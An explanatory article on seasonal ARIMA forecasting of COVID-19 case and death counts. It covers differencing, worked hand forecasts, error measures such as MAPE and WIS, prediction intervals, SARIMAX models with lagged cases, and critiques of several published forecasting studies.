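# Seasonal ARIMA forecasts of epidemic cases and deaths, and choosing their parameters by clustering regions

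## Epidemic counts as time series

A seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average (seasonal ARIMA or SARIMA) model forecasts a series of numbers from the series' past values and the errors of earlier forecasts. Its seasonal part handles a pattern that repeats at a fixed interval. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups fitted these models to the daily case and death counts that governments published, where the repeating pattern mostly follows the working week.

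To fit a SARIMA model, one must first choose its orders, the whole numbers that set how many past values and past errors enter the forecast. Software then estimates the coefficients, the weights on those values and errors. Choosing orders is manageable for a single country but becomes laborious and unreliable for several hundred districts, each with a short and noisy series. One remedy is to group regions whose epidemics look alike and have the regions in each group share orders, coefficients or data. Whether this helps depends a good deal on what the counts contain.

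### What a daily count records

Daily counts of new cases show when cases were reported, which is later than when the infections happened. The national figures in the World Health Organization's *Global coronavirus (COVID-19) data* mostly reflect laboratory-confirmed cases and deaths, and they are dated by when they were reported, not when symptoms began. Someone who caught the virus on the 1st of a month, fell ill on the 6th and took a test on the 8th might enter the statistics on the 10th. People who never take a test are not counted. Testing, case definitions and delays differ between countries, so the same number of infections can produce quite different series.

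The cumulative count is the total of all reports so far, and the daily count is the difference between one day's total and the previous day's. The total should never fall, but health authorities correct their records in bulk, and WHO's *COVID-19 Cases* lists sudden spikes and even negative daily counts among the results. WHO stopped requiring daily reports in August 2023, so most work on daily COVID-19 series uses earlier data.

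Deaths lag behind cases because both the illness and the reporting of deaths take time. *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19*, a systematic review, reports that symptoms usually appear within 6 days of exposure. It puts the average time from first symptoms to death at 15 days for people aged 18 to 64 and 12 days for older people, with the official report coming about 7 days after death. The gap between first symptoms and reported death varies widely between individuals and can reach six weeks. *Using Random Effect Models to Produce Robust Estimates of Death Rates*, which draws on 13 sources from seven countries, gives a similar time from first symptoms to death of about 14 days.

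The lag between reported cases and reported deaths is less regular than expected from the biology of the disease. *Graphical Trajectory Comparison to Identify Errors in Data of COVID-19* measures the time from the peak of cases to the peak of deaths in early waves: 11 days in the United States, 15 in Switzerland, 16 in Austria and Russia, and 22 in Japan. In Brazil, deaths peaked 23 days before cases, which suggests an effect of testing and reporting rather than of the disease. *Case fatality rate considering the lag time from the onset of COVID-19* found that the lag also varied considerably between prefectures within Japan, with deaths sometimes peaking first. A lag measured in one region is therefore a poor estimate of the lag in a neighbouring region. A SARIMA model of deaths alone does not use the lag, since it contains no case counts.

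### Trend, weekly cycle and differencing

The table shows an invented series of 15 daily case counts from one region, beginning on a Monday.

| Day | New cases | Cumulative | Change from previous day | Change from same day last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mon | 80 | 80 | | |
| 2 Tue | 104 | 184 | 24 | |
| 3 Wed | 110 | 294 | 6 | |
| 4 Thu | 108 | 402 | −2 | |
| 5 Fri | 112 | 514 | 4 | |
| 6 Sat | 70 | 584 | −42 | |
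| 7 Sun | 52 | 636 | −18 | |
| 8 Mon | 101 | 737 | 49 | 21 |
| 9 Tue | 123 | 860 | 22 | 19 |
| 10 Wed | 132 | 992 | 9 | 22 |
| 11 Thu | 127 | 1,119 | −5 | 19 |
| 12 Fri | 133 | 1,252 | 6 | 21 |
| 13 Sat | 92 | 1,344 | −41 | 22 |
| 14 Sun | 71 | 1,415 | −21 | 19 |
| 15 Mon | 120 | 1,535 | 49 | 19 |

The series has a trend, which is a sustained rise or fall. Cases rise from 636 in the first full week to 779 in the second. The series also has a weekly cycle, with low counts at weekends, when fewer people take tests and fewer offices report. *Time series graphics*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, defines a pattern as seasonal only if its period is fixed and known. For daily data with a weekly pattern, the period is 7. Waves of infection also rise and fall, but not at fixed intervals, so they are not seasonal, even though they may look regular afterwards.

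Autocorrelation measures how strongly a series correlates with its own earlier values. At a lag of $k$ days, for a series of $T$ values $y_t$ with mean $\bar{y}$, it is

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}(y_t-\bar{y})(y_{t-k}-\bar{y})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\bar{y})^2}$$

For the invented series, $r_1$ is 0.35, $r_3$ is −0.32 and $r_7$ is 0.31. Neighbouring days resemble each other, days three apart often pair a weekday with a weekend, and days a week apart resemble each other again. The value at lag 7 looks low for such a clear cycle because the numerator sums over only eight pairs, while the denominator sums all fifteen squares. The ordinary correlation across those eight pairs is above 0.99. With only a few weeks of data, autocorrelations can badly understate a cycle that is obvious in the table.

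A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelations do not change over time. The invented counts are not stationary, because their mean rises from week to week and also depends on the day of the week. Differencing is the usual way to remove such patterns. Ordinary differencing replaces each value with its change from the day before, which removes the trend but not the weekly cycle. The fourth column still shows a large drop on both Saturdays and a rise of 49 on both Mondays. Seasonal differencing replaces each value with its change from the same day of the previous week, which removes both the trend and the cycle and leaves values between 19 and 22 in the last column.

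Differencing that last column once more gives −2, 3, −3, 2, 1, −3, 0. The extra step doubles the range and makes the values tend to flip sign. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, another chapter of the textbook, warns against such unnecessary differencing. It recommends using as few differences as will make the series stationary, and taking the seasonal one first where the cycle is strong. Real epidemics tend to grow by a percentage rather than a fixed number of cases, so the differences grow too. Taking logarithms first often steadies them, although a day with zero cases has no logarithm.

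### Autoregressive and moving-average terms

Once the series is roughly stationary, the model describes the remaining autocorrelation. An autoregressive term puts a weight on a past value of the series. If a stationary series has a mean of 20, yesterday's value was 25, and the autoregressive coefficient is 0.6, the forecast for today is 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 23. The forecasts then gradually return toward the mean, with 21.8 for tomorrow and 21.1 for the day after.

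A moving-average term adds a weighted past forecast error to the current forecast. If yesterday's forecast was 20 and the actual count was 25, the error was 5, and a coefficient of 0.4 raises today's forecast from 20 to 22. With only one such term, tomorrow's forecast returns to 20. Despite the similar name, the seven-day moving average that newspapers and dashboards published during the pandemic smooths past counts to show the trend and does not forecast future ones.

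The word "integrated" in ARIMA refers to undoing the differencing at the end, which turns forecast changes back into counts.

The standard procedure for building such models comes from the 1970 book *Time Series Analysis: Forecasting and Control* by the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins. The analyst makes the series stationary, uses its autocorrelations to choose likely orders, estimates the coefficients, and then examines the residuals, which are the differences between the observed values and the model's one-step-ahead predictions. If the residuals are still autocorrelated, the analyst goes back and tries other orders. The procedure is the same whatever the series measures, and Box and Jenkins themselves worked with data from a gas furnace.

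Because ARIMA needs only the past values of a series, it was attractive early in the pandemic, when little besides case and death counts was available. Benvenuto, Giovanetti and colleagues (2020), in *Application of the ARIMA model on the COVID-2019 epidemic dataset*, fitted ARIMA models to 22 daily values, from 20 January to 10 February 2020, and forecast the next two days. For 11 February they forecast about 2,070 new confirmed cases and a cumulative total of about 43,600. They found no seasonality, but three weeks of data were unlikely to reveal any. The model orders in the paper's specification table also differ from those in its methods text, so the exact models are hard to reconstruct. The paper shows effectively how little data the method needs, but it is much weaker evidence that the forecasts were good, because it doesn't compare them with later counts.

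Compartmental models divide a population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered people, and use rates of transmission and recovery to calculate how many people move between the groups each day. They can therefore represent a shrinking pool of susceptible people or a cut in social contacts, which a SARIMA model of counts cannot. However, researchers know few of the rates well in the first weeks of an outbreak.

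### Measuring forecast error

A fair test of a forecast uses held-out data, meaning observations that the forecaster did not use to choose or fit the model. The forecast origin is the last day whose data the model may use, and the horizon is the number of days or weeks from the origin to the day being forecast. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) distinguishes a fixed origin, which gives one test period, from a rolling origin, which moves forward through the series and gives many. The difference matters for epidemics because a single test period may fall entirely in the quiet period on one side of a wave.

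The same authors insist on simple baselines. The naïve forecast repeats the last observed value. The seasonal naïve forecast repeats the value from the same weekday in the last observed week, and is the natural minimum standard for daily counts. Suppose we fit a model to days 1 to 12 of the invented series and test it on days 13 to 15. The naïve forecast is 133 for all three days and misses by 41, 62 and 13 cases. The seasonal naïve forecasts are 70, 52 and 101, which miss by 22, 19 and 19.

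Three measures condense such errors into one number. With $y_t$ for the observed value, $e_t$ for the observed value minus the forecast, and $n$ for the number of forecasts, they are the mean absolute error (MAE), the root mean squared error (RMSE) and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE):

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{|e_1|+\dots+|e_n|}{n} \qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{e_1^2+\dots+e_n^2}{n}} \qquad \text{MAPE}=\frac{100}{n}\left(\frac{|e_1|}{|y_1|}+\dots+\frac{|e_n|}{|y_n|}\right)$$

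| Measure | Naïve | Seasonal naïve |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 38.7 cases | 20.0 cases |
| RMSE | 43.6 cases | 20.0 cases |
| MAPE | 47.6% | 22.2% |

Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the RMSE exceeds the MAE when the errors differ in size, as in the naïve column. Both measures are in cases, so a populous region will usually have larger values than a small one even if its forecasts are no worse. MAPE does not depend on scale but is unreliable for small counts. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, show that percentage errors become infinite or undefined when observed values are zero, which is common for daily deaths in a small district. They propose the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the error by the average one-step error of the naïve forecast on the fitting data.

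MAPE also makes forecasts of cumulative counts look more accurate, so a low percentage error in a COVID-19 paper means little unless the reader knows which series it refers to. The seasonal naïve forecasts above imply cumulative totals of 1,322, 1,374 and 1,475 for the three test days, against true totals of 1,344, 1,415 and 1,535. Their MAPE is 2.8% on these totals but 22.2% on daily counts. The percentage is lower for the totals because the denominator includes earlier cases, which were already known. Similarly, the intervals that Benvenuto and colleagues gave for 11 February extend about 3% either side of the forecast for the cumulative total, and 37% either side for new cases.

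All these measures judge a single number per day. Health officials also need to know how uncertain it is, and many forecasters therefore publish prediction intervals, such as a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score them. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, the interval score $IS_\alpha$ is the width $u-l$, plus a penalty of $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines $K$ such intervals with the error of the median forecast $m$:

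$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Suppose the forecast for day 15, which had 120 cases, has a median of 110 and a single 80% interval from 95 to 118. The interval is 23 wide and the outcome lies 2 above it, so the interval score is 23 + 10 × 2 = 43, and the WIS is (5 + 4.3) / 1.5 = 6.2. Lower scores are better. A wider interval, from 95 to 125, would have contained the outcome and reduced the WIS to 5.3. For a forecast with only a median, the WIS equals the absolute error.

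The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts for the United States from many teams in a common format, asked for a median and 11 prediction intervals, from 10% to 98%. Along with the WIS, evaluators often report coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals, which should be close to 80% for 80% intervals. To rank many models, they also use a relative WIS, which averages the ratios of each model's score to the other models' scores. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater signals, describes the WIS as the de facto standard in the field and uses an ARIMA model as its baseline.

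## How a seasonal ARIMA model produces a forecast

Statisticians write a seasonal ARIMA model as a single equation using the backshift operator $B$, which moves a series back one time step, so $By_t=y_{t-1}$ and $B^7y_t=y_{t-7}$. This notation is convenient because expressions in $B$ can be multiplied out like ordinary polynomials.

### The equation term by term

The change from the previous day is $(1-B)y_t$, and the change from the same day of the previous week is $(1-B^7)y_t$. Taking both differences gives

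$$(1-B)(1-B^7)y_t=y_t-y_{t-1}-y_{t-7}+y_{t-8}$$

For day 15 of the invented series, this is 120 − 71 − 101 + 52 = 0, the last of the twice-differenced values.

*ARIMA Models*, a chapter of an online time series textbook on Quarto Pub, gives the full SARIMA$(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)_s$ model with weighted past values on the left and weighted past errors on the right:

$$\phi(B)\,\Phi(B^s)\,(1-B)^d(1-B^s)^D\,y_t=c+\theta(B)\,\Theta(B^s)\,e_t$$

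| Factor | Written out | What it weights in daily data |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi(B)$ | $1-\phi_1B-\dots-\phi_pB^p$ | The last $p$ days |
| $\Phi(B^s)$ | $1-\Phi_1B^s-\dots-\Phi_PB^{Ps}$ | The same weekday in the last $P$ weeks |
| $\theta(B)$ | $1+\theta_1B+\dots+\theta_qB^q$ | The errors of the last $q$ days |
| $\Theta(B^s)$ | $1+\Theta_1B^s+\dots+\Theta_QB^{Qs}$ | The errors on the same weekday in the last $Q$ weeks |

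The error $e_t$ is the part of today's count that the model cannot predict from past data. The model treats these errors as independent, with a mean of zero and a constant variance $\sigma^2$. The constant $c$ is usually zero once the series has been differenced twice, because a nonzero constant would then add an accelerating trend to the forecast.

The seasonal and non-seasonal factors multiply because the model describes two time scales at once. Pollock, in *Seasonal Models and Seasonal Adjustment*, derives this for monthly data, and the argument carries over to weeks. Suppose the days of the week had nothing to do with each other. An analyst could then split the series into seven, one for Mondays, one for Tuesdays and so on, and use the same model for each:

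$$(1-B^7)y_t=(1+\Theta B^7)u_t$$

In reality, an unexpectedly high Monday often precedes a high Tuesday, so the errors $u_t$ are correlated from day to day and need a model of their own:

$$(1-B)u_t=(1+\theta B)e_t$$

Applying $(1-B)$ to both sides of the weekly equation and substituting the daily one gives

$$(1-B)(1-B^7)y_t=(1+\theta B)(1+\Theta B^7)e_t$$

This is SARIMA$(0,1,1)(0,1,1)_7$. Box and Jenkins fitted the same model, with 12 in place of 7, to the logarithms of monthly airline passenger numbers, and it remains a common starting point for seasonal data.

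Multiplying the factors also leaves fewer coefficients to estimate. The right-hand side expands to errors at lags 1, 7 and 8, but the weight at lag 8 is $\theta\Theta$, so the software estimates two coefficients instead of three, which helps when a district has only a few months of data.

Pollock also points out that the seasonal difference contains an ordinary difference, because $1-B^7=(1-B)(1+B+\dots+B^6)$. This is why the seasonal difference alone removed the trend from the invented series.

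Sign conventions for moving-average coefficients vary, which matters when comparing published values. Gu (2024), in *Seasonal Models*, writes the moving-average factors as $(1-\theta B)(1-\Theta B^{12})$, with minus signs, so a coefficient of −0.5 in the notation used here would be +0.5 in Gu's.

### One forecast by hand

Multiplying out both sides of the SARIMA$(0,1,1)(0,1,1)_7$ equation and moving everything except today's count to the right gives

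$$y_t=y_{t-1}+y_{t-7}-y_{t-8}+e_t+\theta e_{t-1}+\Theta e_{t-7}+\theta\Theta e_{t-8}$$

Suppose today is Monday and we want to forecast Tuesday's cases, with $\theta=-0.5$ and $\Theta=-0.6$. These values are realistic, because Stoffer obtains −0.40 and −0.56 for the airline data in *ARIMA Models in R*.

| Day | Lag from Tuesday | Cases | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday (today) | 1 | 120 | 10 |
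| Tuesday last week | 7 | 100 | −5 |
| Monday last week | 8 | 90 | 4 |

The counts alone give a forecast of 120 + 100 − 90 = 130, which is today's 120 cases plus last week's rise of 10 from Monday to Tuesday.

The errors then adjust this figure. Today's count was 10 above its forecast, which contributes −0.5 × 10 = −5 because part of the excess is assumed to be noise. Last Tuesday's count was 5 below its forecast, which adds −0.6 × −5 = 3 because that count was probably low for a Tuesday. The error at lag 8 adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The coming Tuesday's error is unknown and has a mean of zero, so it adds nothing to the forecast. The forecast is 130 − 5 + 3 + 1.2 = 129.2 cases.

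The two coefficients therefore control how quickly the weights on older data shrink. The Quarto Pub textbook shows that a model with one ordinary difference and one moving-average term is the same as simple exponential smoothing, which averages past values with shrinking weights. With $\theta=-0.5$, those weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The seasonal term does the same for past weekly patterns. With $\Theta=-0.6$, the patterns of the last three weeks have weights of 0.4, 0.24 and 0.144, starting with the most recent. A value of $\Theta$ close to −1 would average the pattern over many weeks, while a value of zero would copy last week's.

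### Forecasting several days ahead

To forecast Wednesday as well, the analyst applies the same equation one day later. Lecture notes from Florida State University give the rules: keep observed values and past errors as they are, replace future values with their forecasts, and set future errors to zero. If last Wednesday had 108 cases and an error of 5, the forecast for this Wednesday is

$$129.2+108-100+(-0.6\times5)+(0.3\times-5)=132.7$$

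Thursday's forecast uses Wednesday's in the same way. From the ninth day, the equation contains no past errors, and the forecasts repeat a fixed weekly pattern around a straight line.

The error in each forecast also affects later forecasts. Suppose Tuesday's count is 135, which is 5.8 above the forecast. Rerunning the equation with the new count and error raises Wednesday's forecast by half the error, from 132.7 to 135.6. The forecasts for the following five days also rise by half the error. Next Tuesday's forecast rises by 0.9 of the error, because the error also changes the estimate of a normal Tuesday's count.

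These shares are known as psi weights, $\psi_j$, where $j$ is the number of days since the surprise and $\psi_0=1$. They determine how fast the prediction intervals widen. The variance of the forecast error $h$ days ahead is

$$v_h=\sigma^2\left(1+\psi_1^2+\psi_2^2+\dots+\psi_{h-1}^2\right)$$

and a 95% interval extends $1.96\sqrt{v_h}$ either side of the forecast. The table shows the result for the worked example if the one-day errors have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 8 cases.

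| Days ahead | Standard deviation of forecast error | 95% interval, either side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 cases | 15.7 cases |
| 2 | 8.9 | 17.5 |
| 7 | 12.6 | 24.8 |
| 8 | 14.6 | 28.5 |
| 14 | 20.0 | 39.2 |
| 28 | 36.9 | 72.3 |

The forecast interval keeps widening because of differencing. For a stationary model with one moving-average term, Hitchcock's *STAT 520* gives the forecast error variance as $\sigma^2$ for the first step and $\sigma^2(1+\theta^2)$ for every later one, so the interval stops growing after two steps. With differencing, the interval never stops growing, and each further difference makes it grow faster. The Quarto Pub textbook describes forecasts from more than two differences as almost useless for this reason.

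Even these intervals are usually too narrow. freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five sources of error: random variation in individual values, errors in the estimated coefficients, uncertainty about the orders, doubt whether the model was right for the past, and doubt whether it will stay right. In an epidemic, the last is probably the largest. The formula for $v_h$ covers only the random variation and treats the estimated coefficients as the true ones, which *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models* (Snyder, Ord and Koehler) calls the plug-in method. Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) also finds that intervals tend to be too narrow, because models often forecast new data less accurately than their fit to old data suggests.

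### Estimating the coefficients

So far the coefficients have been given. In practice, software estimates them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed series most probable. For any trial values of $\theta$ and $\Theta$, the software runs through the series and calculates the one-step-ahead error for each day. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the logarithm of the likelihood for $n$ errors is

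$$\log L=-\frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{n}e_t^2$$

The likelihood is therefore highest where the sum of squared errors is lowest. The software tries different values until it can't reduce the sum any further.

The invented 15-day series is short enough to fit by hand. After both differencing steps, its values are −2, 3, −3, 2, 1, −3 and 0. In a model with a single moving-average term, each error is the current value minus $\theta$ times the previous error, and we set the unknown error before the first value to zero. The squared errors sum to 36.0 at $\theta=0$, 21.6 at $\theta=-0.5$, 17.1 at $\theta=-0.9$ and 18.0 at $\theta=-1$, so the best estimate is about −0.9.

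Because the estimate is so close to −1, the factor $(1-0.9B)$ on the right almost cancels the $(1-B)$ on the left. This suggests that the ordinary difference was unnecessary, as did the repeated sign changes in the differenced values.

Setting the starting error to zero is a shortcut. Most software instead calculates the exact likelihood, which accounts for the unknown errors before the series began. The two methods give similar results for long series but can differ noticeably for short ones.

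A longer series also gives more precise coefficient estimates. Penn State's *Seasonal Models* uses 600 months of river-flow data and reports a seasonal moving-average coefficient of −0.88 with a standard error of 0.02. Two months of daily counts from one region would give much less precise estimates. Many local COVID-19 series have few data points, and O'Reilly's *Forecasting*, a chapter from a later edition of Box and Jenkins's book, treats errors in the coefficients as a serious problem for forecasts only in such short series.

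### Transforming the counts

The analyst has to choose a scale before fitting the model. The model assumes that errors stay about the same size, but an error of 50 cases is large when a region reports 100 cases a day and small when it reports 10,000. Taking logarithms turns equal percentage changes into equal differences. The worked forecast would then start from the ratio between last week's Monday and Tuesday cases instead of the difference. Cases rose from 90 to 100 between those days, so today's 120 becomes 120 × 100/90 = 133.3 before any correction for errors.

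The logarithm belongs to a family known as the Box-Cox transformation:

$$y^{(\lambda)}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{y^\lambda-1}{\lambda} & \lambda\neq0\\[2mm]\log y & \lambda=0\end{cases}$$

With $\lambda=1$ the data keep their original shape, and $\lambda=0.5$ amounts to taking square roots. Square roots compress large counts less than logarithms do, and they work for days with zero cases. Another common way to handle zeros is to add 1 to every count before taking logarithms, although this distorts growth rates when counts are very small.

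Forecasts made on the log scale have to be converted back into cases, as either a median or a mean. Reversing the logarithm gives the median of the forecast distribution, which the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The mean is higher because the distribution has a long upper tail. If the forecast error on the log scale has a standard deviation of $s$, the mean is the median times $e^{s^2/2}$. For a median of 130 cases, the mean is 132.6 when $s=0.2$ and 147.3 when $s=0.5$, which is more typical of a two-week horizon.

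The SAS documentation page *Forecasting Step* describes options for forecasting either the mean or the median. The choice matters when district forecasts have to add up to a national figure, because the district means sum to the national mean, which is generally not true of medians.

Taking logs also changes the shape of the forecast interval. With $s=0.5$, the 95% interval around a median of 130 runs from 49 to 346 cases, much further above the forecast than below it. That is reasonable for an epidemic that may be about to grow. The lower limit also can't be negative, as it can when the model is fitted on the original scale. Penn State's river-flow model, for example, produces some negative limits, which the course suggests cutting off at zero.

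### Daily or cumulative counts

Researchers also have to choose between daily and cumulative counts, and the choice matters less than it seems. If $C_t$ is the cumulative count, then the daily count is $y_t=(1-B)C_t$. It follows that

$$(1-B)^2C_t=(1-B)y_t$$

Differencing the cumulative count twice gives the same series as differencing the daily count once. A model of cumulative counts with $d=2$ is therefore equivalent to a model of daily counts with $d=1$ if all other orders are equal. Their one-day-ahead forecast errors are also identical, because the previous day's total is already known.

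Ali, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting COVID-19 in Pakistan*, provide an example. They fitted a SARIMA$(0,2,1)(1,0,0)_7$ model to Pakistan's cumulative confirmed cases from late February to 24 June 2020. They chose cumulative counts because irregular reporting made the daily figures less stable. The equation printed in the paper leaves out the differencing, but the orders and the two coefficients, 0.3636 and 0.2305, are enough to reconstruct the model. In terms of daily cases, it is

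$$y_t=y_{t-1}+0.2305\,(y_{t-7}-y_{t-8})+e_t+0.3636\,e_{t-1}$$

The forecast is yesterday's count, plus about a quarter of the change between the same two weekdays last week, plus about a third of yesterday's error. The positive weight on yesterday's error is unusual because it raises the next forecast further after a surprisingly high day, whereas with noisy daily counts the forecast normally needs a downward correction. The models for recoveries and deaths in the same paper have negative weights on yesterday's error, −0.8189 and −0.5814.

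Ali and colleagues forecast a total of 231,239 cases by 4 July, ten days ahead, with a 95% interval from 219,648 to 242,832. The interval extends about 5% either side of the total. But 192,970 of those cases had already occurred by 24 June, so the forecast was for about 38,300 new cases, and the interval extends 30% either side of that number.

The paper recommends the model because its RMSE of 413.90 was the lowest of eleven methods. Holt's linear trend, a form of exponential smoothing, came close with 422.97. The data end the day before the forecasts begin, so these errors were measured on the data used for fitting and are weak evidence of how well either method forecasts.

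Epidemiologists have a stronger objection to cumulative counts, which is that fitting a model to them can produce misleading confidence intervals. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three levels of noise. They then fitted a compartmental model to the outbreaks to estimate the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. When they used cumulative counts, their 99% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

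This happens because each day's total includes all the errors of earlier days, while the fitting method assumed independent errors. The review *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* found the same pattern in published Ebola studies, where intervals for this number were about 85% narrower in models that used cumulative counts.

The objection does not apply in the same way to a SARIMA model with enough differencing, because differencing undoes the accumulation before the software estimates anything. It also brings back all the noise that made the daily counts look unstable, so the smoothness of the cumulative curve is no real advantage.

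Model orders from two studies are comparable only if both used the same kind of count, cumulative or daily. The seasonal difference of a cumulative count, $C_t-C_{t-7}$, is the number of new cases in the past seven days. A SARIMA$(0,1,1)(0,1,1)_7$ model of cumulative counts is therefore equivalent to a SARIMA$(0,0,1)(0,1,1)_7$ model of daily counts, not to the model in the worked example.

### Choosing the cycle length

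The cycle length $s$ depends on how often the data arrive and which repeating pattern the model needs to capture. For daily COVID-19 counts it is 7. For a disease that returns every winter, such as influenza, it is 52 for weekly data and 12 for monthly data. A year is slightly longer than 52 weeks, so a 52-week cycle gradually drifts from the calendar.

Yearly cycles also require far more history than weekly ones. Taking the first seasonal difference uses up a full year of data, and the model needs several more years to distinguish a typical winter from an exceptional one. That much COVID-19 data did not exist in 2020 or 2021, whereas eight weeks of daily data contain eight complete weekly cycles.

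In *A Comparative Analysis of Traditional and Deep Learning Time Series Architectures*, Agyemang, Rodrigo and Agbenyeavu (2025) fitted SARIMA models with a yearly season to 168 months of influenza A cases in the United States, from January 2009 to December 2022, and tested them on the 12 months of 2023. Of 20 candidates, they chose SARIMA$(0,1,3)(0,0,1)_{12}$. Its coefficients are 0.154, −0.599 and −0.431 for the last three months' errors and 0.294 for the error a year earlier.

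According to the psi weights, if one month has 1,000 more cases than forecast, the forecasts for the next three months rise by 1,154, 555 and 124 cases. This resembles a flu wave that lasts a few months. A year later, the increase rises again to 418 cases, then 463 and 287 in the following two months. The model has no seasonal difference and no seasonal autoregressive term, so it accounts for winter only through the previous year's forecast errors. The coefficient on those errors, 0.294, is also uncertain. Its standard error is 0.106 even with 14 years of data, so values from about 0.09 to 0.50 are plausible.

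Monthly cases in this series ranged from 12 to 151,234, and the authors modelled them without a transformation. Their checks found no autocorrelation in the residuals, but the residuals were not normally distributed and their variance was not constant. Forecast intervals from such a model would be too wide in summer and too narrow in winter. Taking logarithms would have been an obvious remedy, but the authors turned to neural networks instead.

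They conclude that all six neural networks clearly outperformed SARIMA, but their figures do not support this. The best network, a transformer, has a mean squared error of 0.0433, compared with about 875 million for SARIMA, but the two numbers are on different scales. They rescaled the counts to between 0 and 1 for the networks and appear to have left the errors on that scale. Converted back to cases, the transformer's mean squared error would be about 990 million, slightly worse than SARIMA's.

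The paper also reports Theil's U1, a scale-independent measure of error for which lower is better. SARIMA scored 0.466, the transformer 0.469, and the other networks between 0.477 and 0.551. This suggests that SARIMA and the transformer were about equally accurate, but the result is tentative because it comes from a single test year.

### Adding earlier cases to a model of deaths

Since a rise in cases usually announces a rise in deaths, a SARIMAX model of deaths adds earlier case counts to the equation. The X stands for exogenous, meaning that the extra series, known as an external regressor, comes from outside the model. *Integrating County-Level Socioeconomic Data for COVID-19 Forecasting in the United States* uses models of this type for clusters of counties. With deaths $y_t$, cases $x_t$ and a lag of 14 days, the model is

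$$y_t=\beta x_{t-14}+n_t$$

$$\phi(B)\,\Phi(B^7)\,(1-B)^d(1-B^7)^D\,n_t=\theta(B)\,\Theta(B^7)\,e_t$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is roughly the number of reported deaths per reported case. The remainder $n_t$ is the part of the deaths that earlier cases do not explain, and it follows its own SARIMA model. Lancaster University's *Forecasting (prediction, extrapolation) using ARIMA models* explains that a forecast has to include both the part explained by cases and the predicted remainder, because the remainder is correlated over time.

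Suppose $\beta$ is 0.015 and there were 4,000 cases 14 days before the forecast date. The regression part gives 60 deaths. If yesterday's deaths were 8 above the regression's value, and the remainder has a single autoregressive coefficient of 0.5, the forecast rises by 4 to 64.

The model can forecast deaths for the next 14 days from case counts that are already available. For day 15, it needs a forecast of tomorrow's cases, and any error in that forecast affects the death forecast. If the case forecast is 1,000 too high, the death forecast is 15 too high.

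Standard software leaves the error in the case forecast out of its intervals for deaths. *Forecasting*, a section of Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's textbook, warns that intervals from regression models treat the future values of the regressor as known. Suppose the death model alone has a standard deviation of 10, and the case forecast has a standard deviation of 1,000, which adds an error with a standard deviation of 15 to the death forecast. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{10^2+15^2}=18$, so the reported interval would be a little over half as wide as it should be.

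A single lag of 14 days is also a simplification, because the gap between cases and deaths varies considerably between people and between regions. A model can include several lags, for example from 10 to 21 days, each with its own coefficient. Only forecasts up to 10 days ahead, the length of the shortest lag, then rely entirely on observed cases.

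## Choosing the orders for a single region

The worked forecasts above started from given orders, but for a real region the analyst has to choose them. The weekly cycle fixes $s$ at 7, which leaves six whole numbers to choose: $p$, $d$, $q$, $P$, $D$ and $Q$. Analysts usually choose $d$ and $D$ first, because the amount of differencing determines which series the other four orders describe.

### How often to difference

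A series has a unit root if the effect of a random shock never fades. The simplest example is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Differencing removes a unit root. The augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test starts from the assumption that a series has a unit root, and rejects it only on strong evidence. The KPSS test starts from the assumption that there is none. A few weeks of counts often provide too little evidence to reject either assumption, so the ADF test tends to indicate differencing where the KPSS test does not.

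*Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, which describes the auto.arima function in the statistical language R, recommends the KPSS test because it leads to fewer unnecessary differences. The function tests the series, differences it if the result is significant, and repeats this until a result is not significant. For the seasonal difference, the article uses the Canova-Hansen test, which checks whether the seasonal pattern changes enough over time to need differencing. If the pattern is stable, seasonal autoregressive and moving-average terms can model it. R Documentation's *Fit best ARIMA model to univariate time series* now lists a measure of seasonal strength as the default instead, so different versions of the function may choose different values of $D$ for the same data.

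Nau (2014), in *Introduction to ARIMA models*, gives almost the opposite advice. He insists on a seasonal difference when the seasonal pattern is strong and stable, because otherwise the pattern fades in long forecasts. With a single seasonal autoregressive coefficient of 0.8, for example, the forecast weekly pattern shrinks to 64% of its size after two weeks and 41% after four. The disagreement matters little for a one-week forecast.

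Fast growth makes the tests harder to use. If weekly cases go from 100 to 200, 400 and 800, the changes are 100, 200 and 400, which double just as the counts do. No number of ordinary differences makes such a series stationary unless the analyst takes logarithms first. This may explain a result in *SARIMA Model Forecasting Performance of the COVID-19 Daily Statistics in Thailand* (Duangchaemkarn, Boonchieng and colleagues, 2022), which used training data from 123 days of the Omicron wave, from 1 December 2021 to 2 April 2022. After one difference, the ADF test rejected a unit root for daily deaths (p < 0.01) but not for daily cases (p = 0.31). The weekly cycle that remained in the data may also have contributed. The paper then used one ordinary and one seasonal difference for both series.

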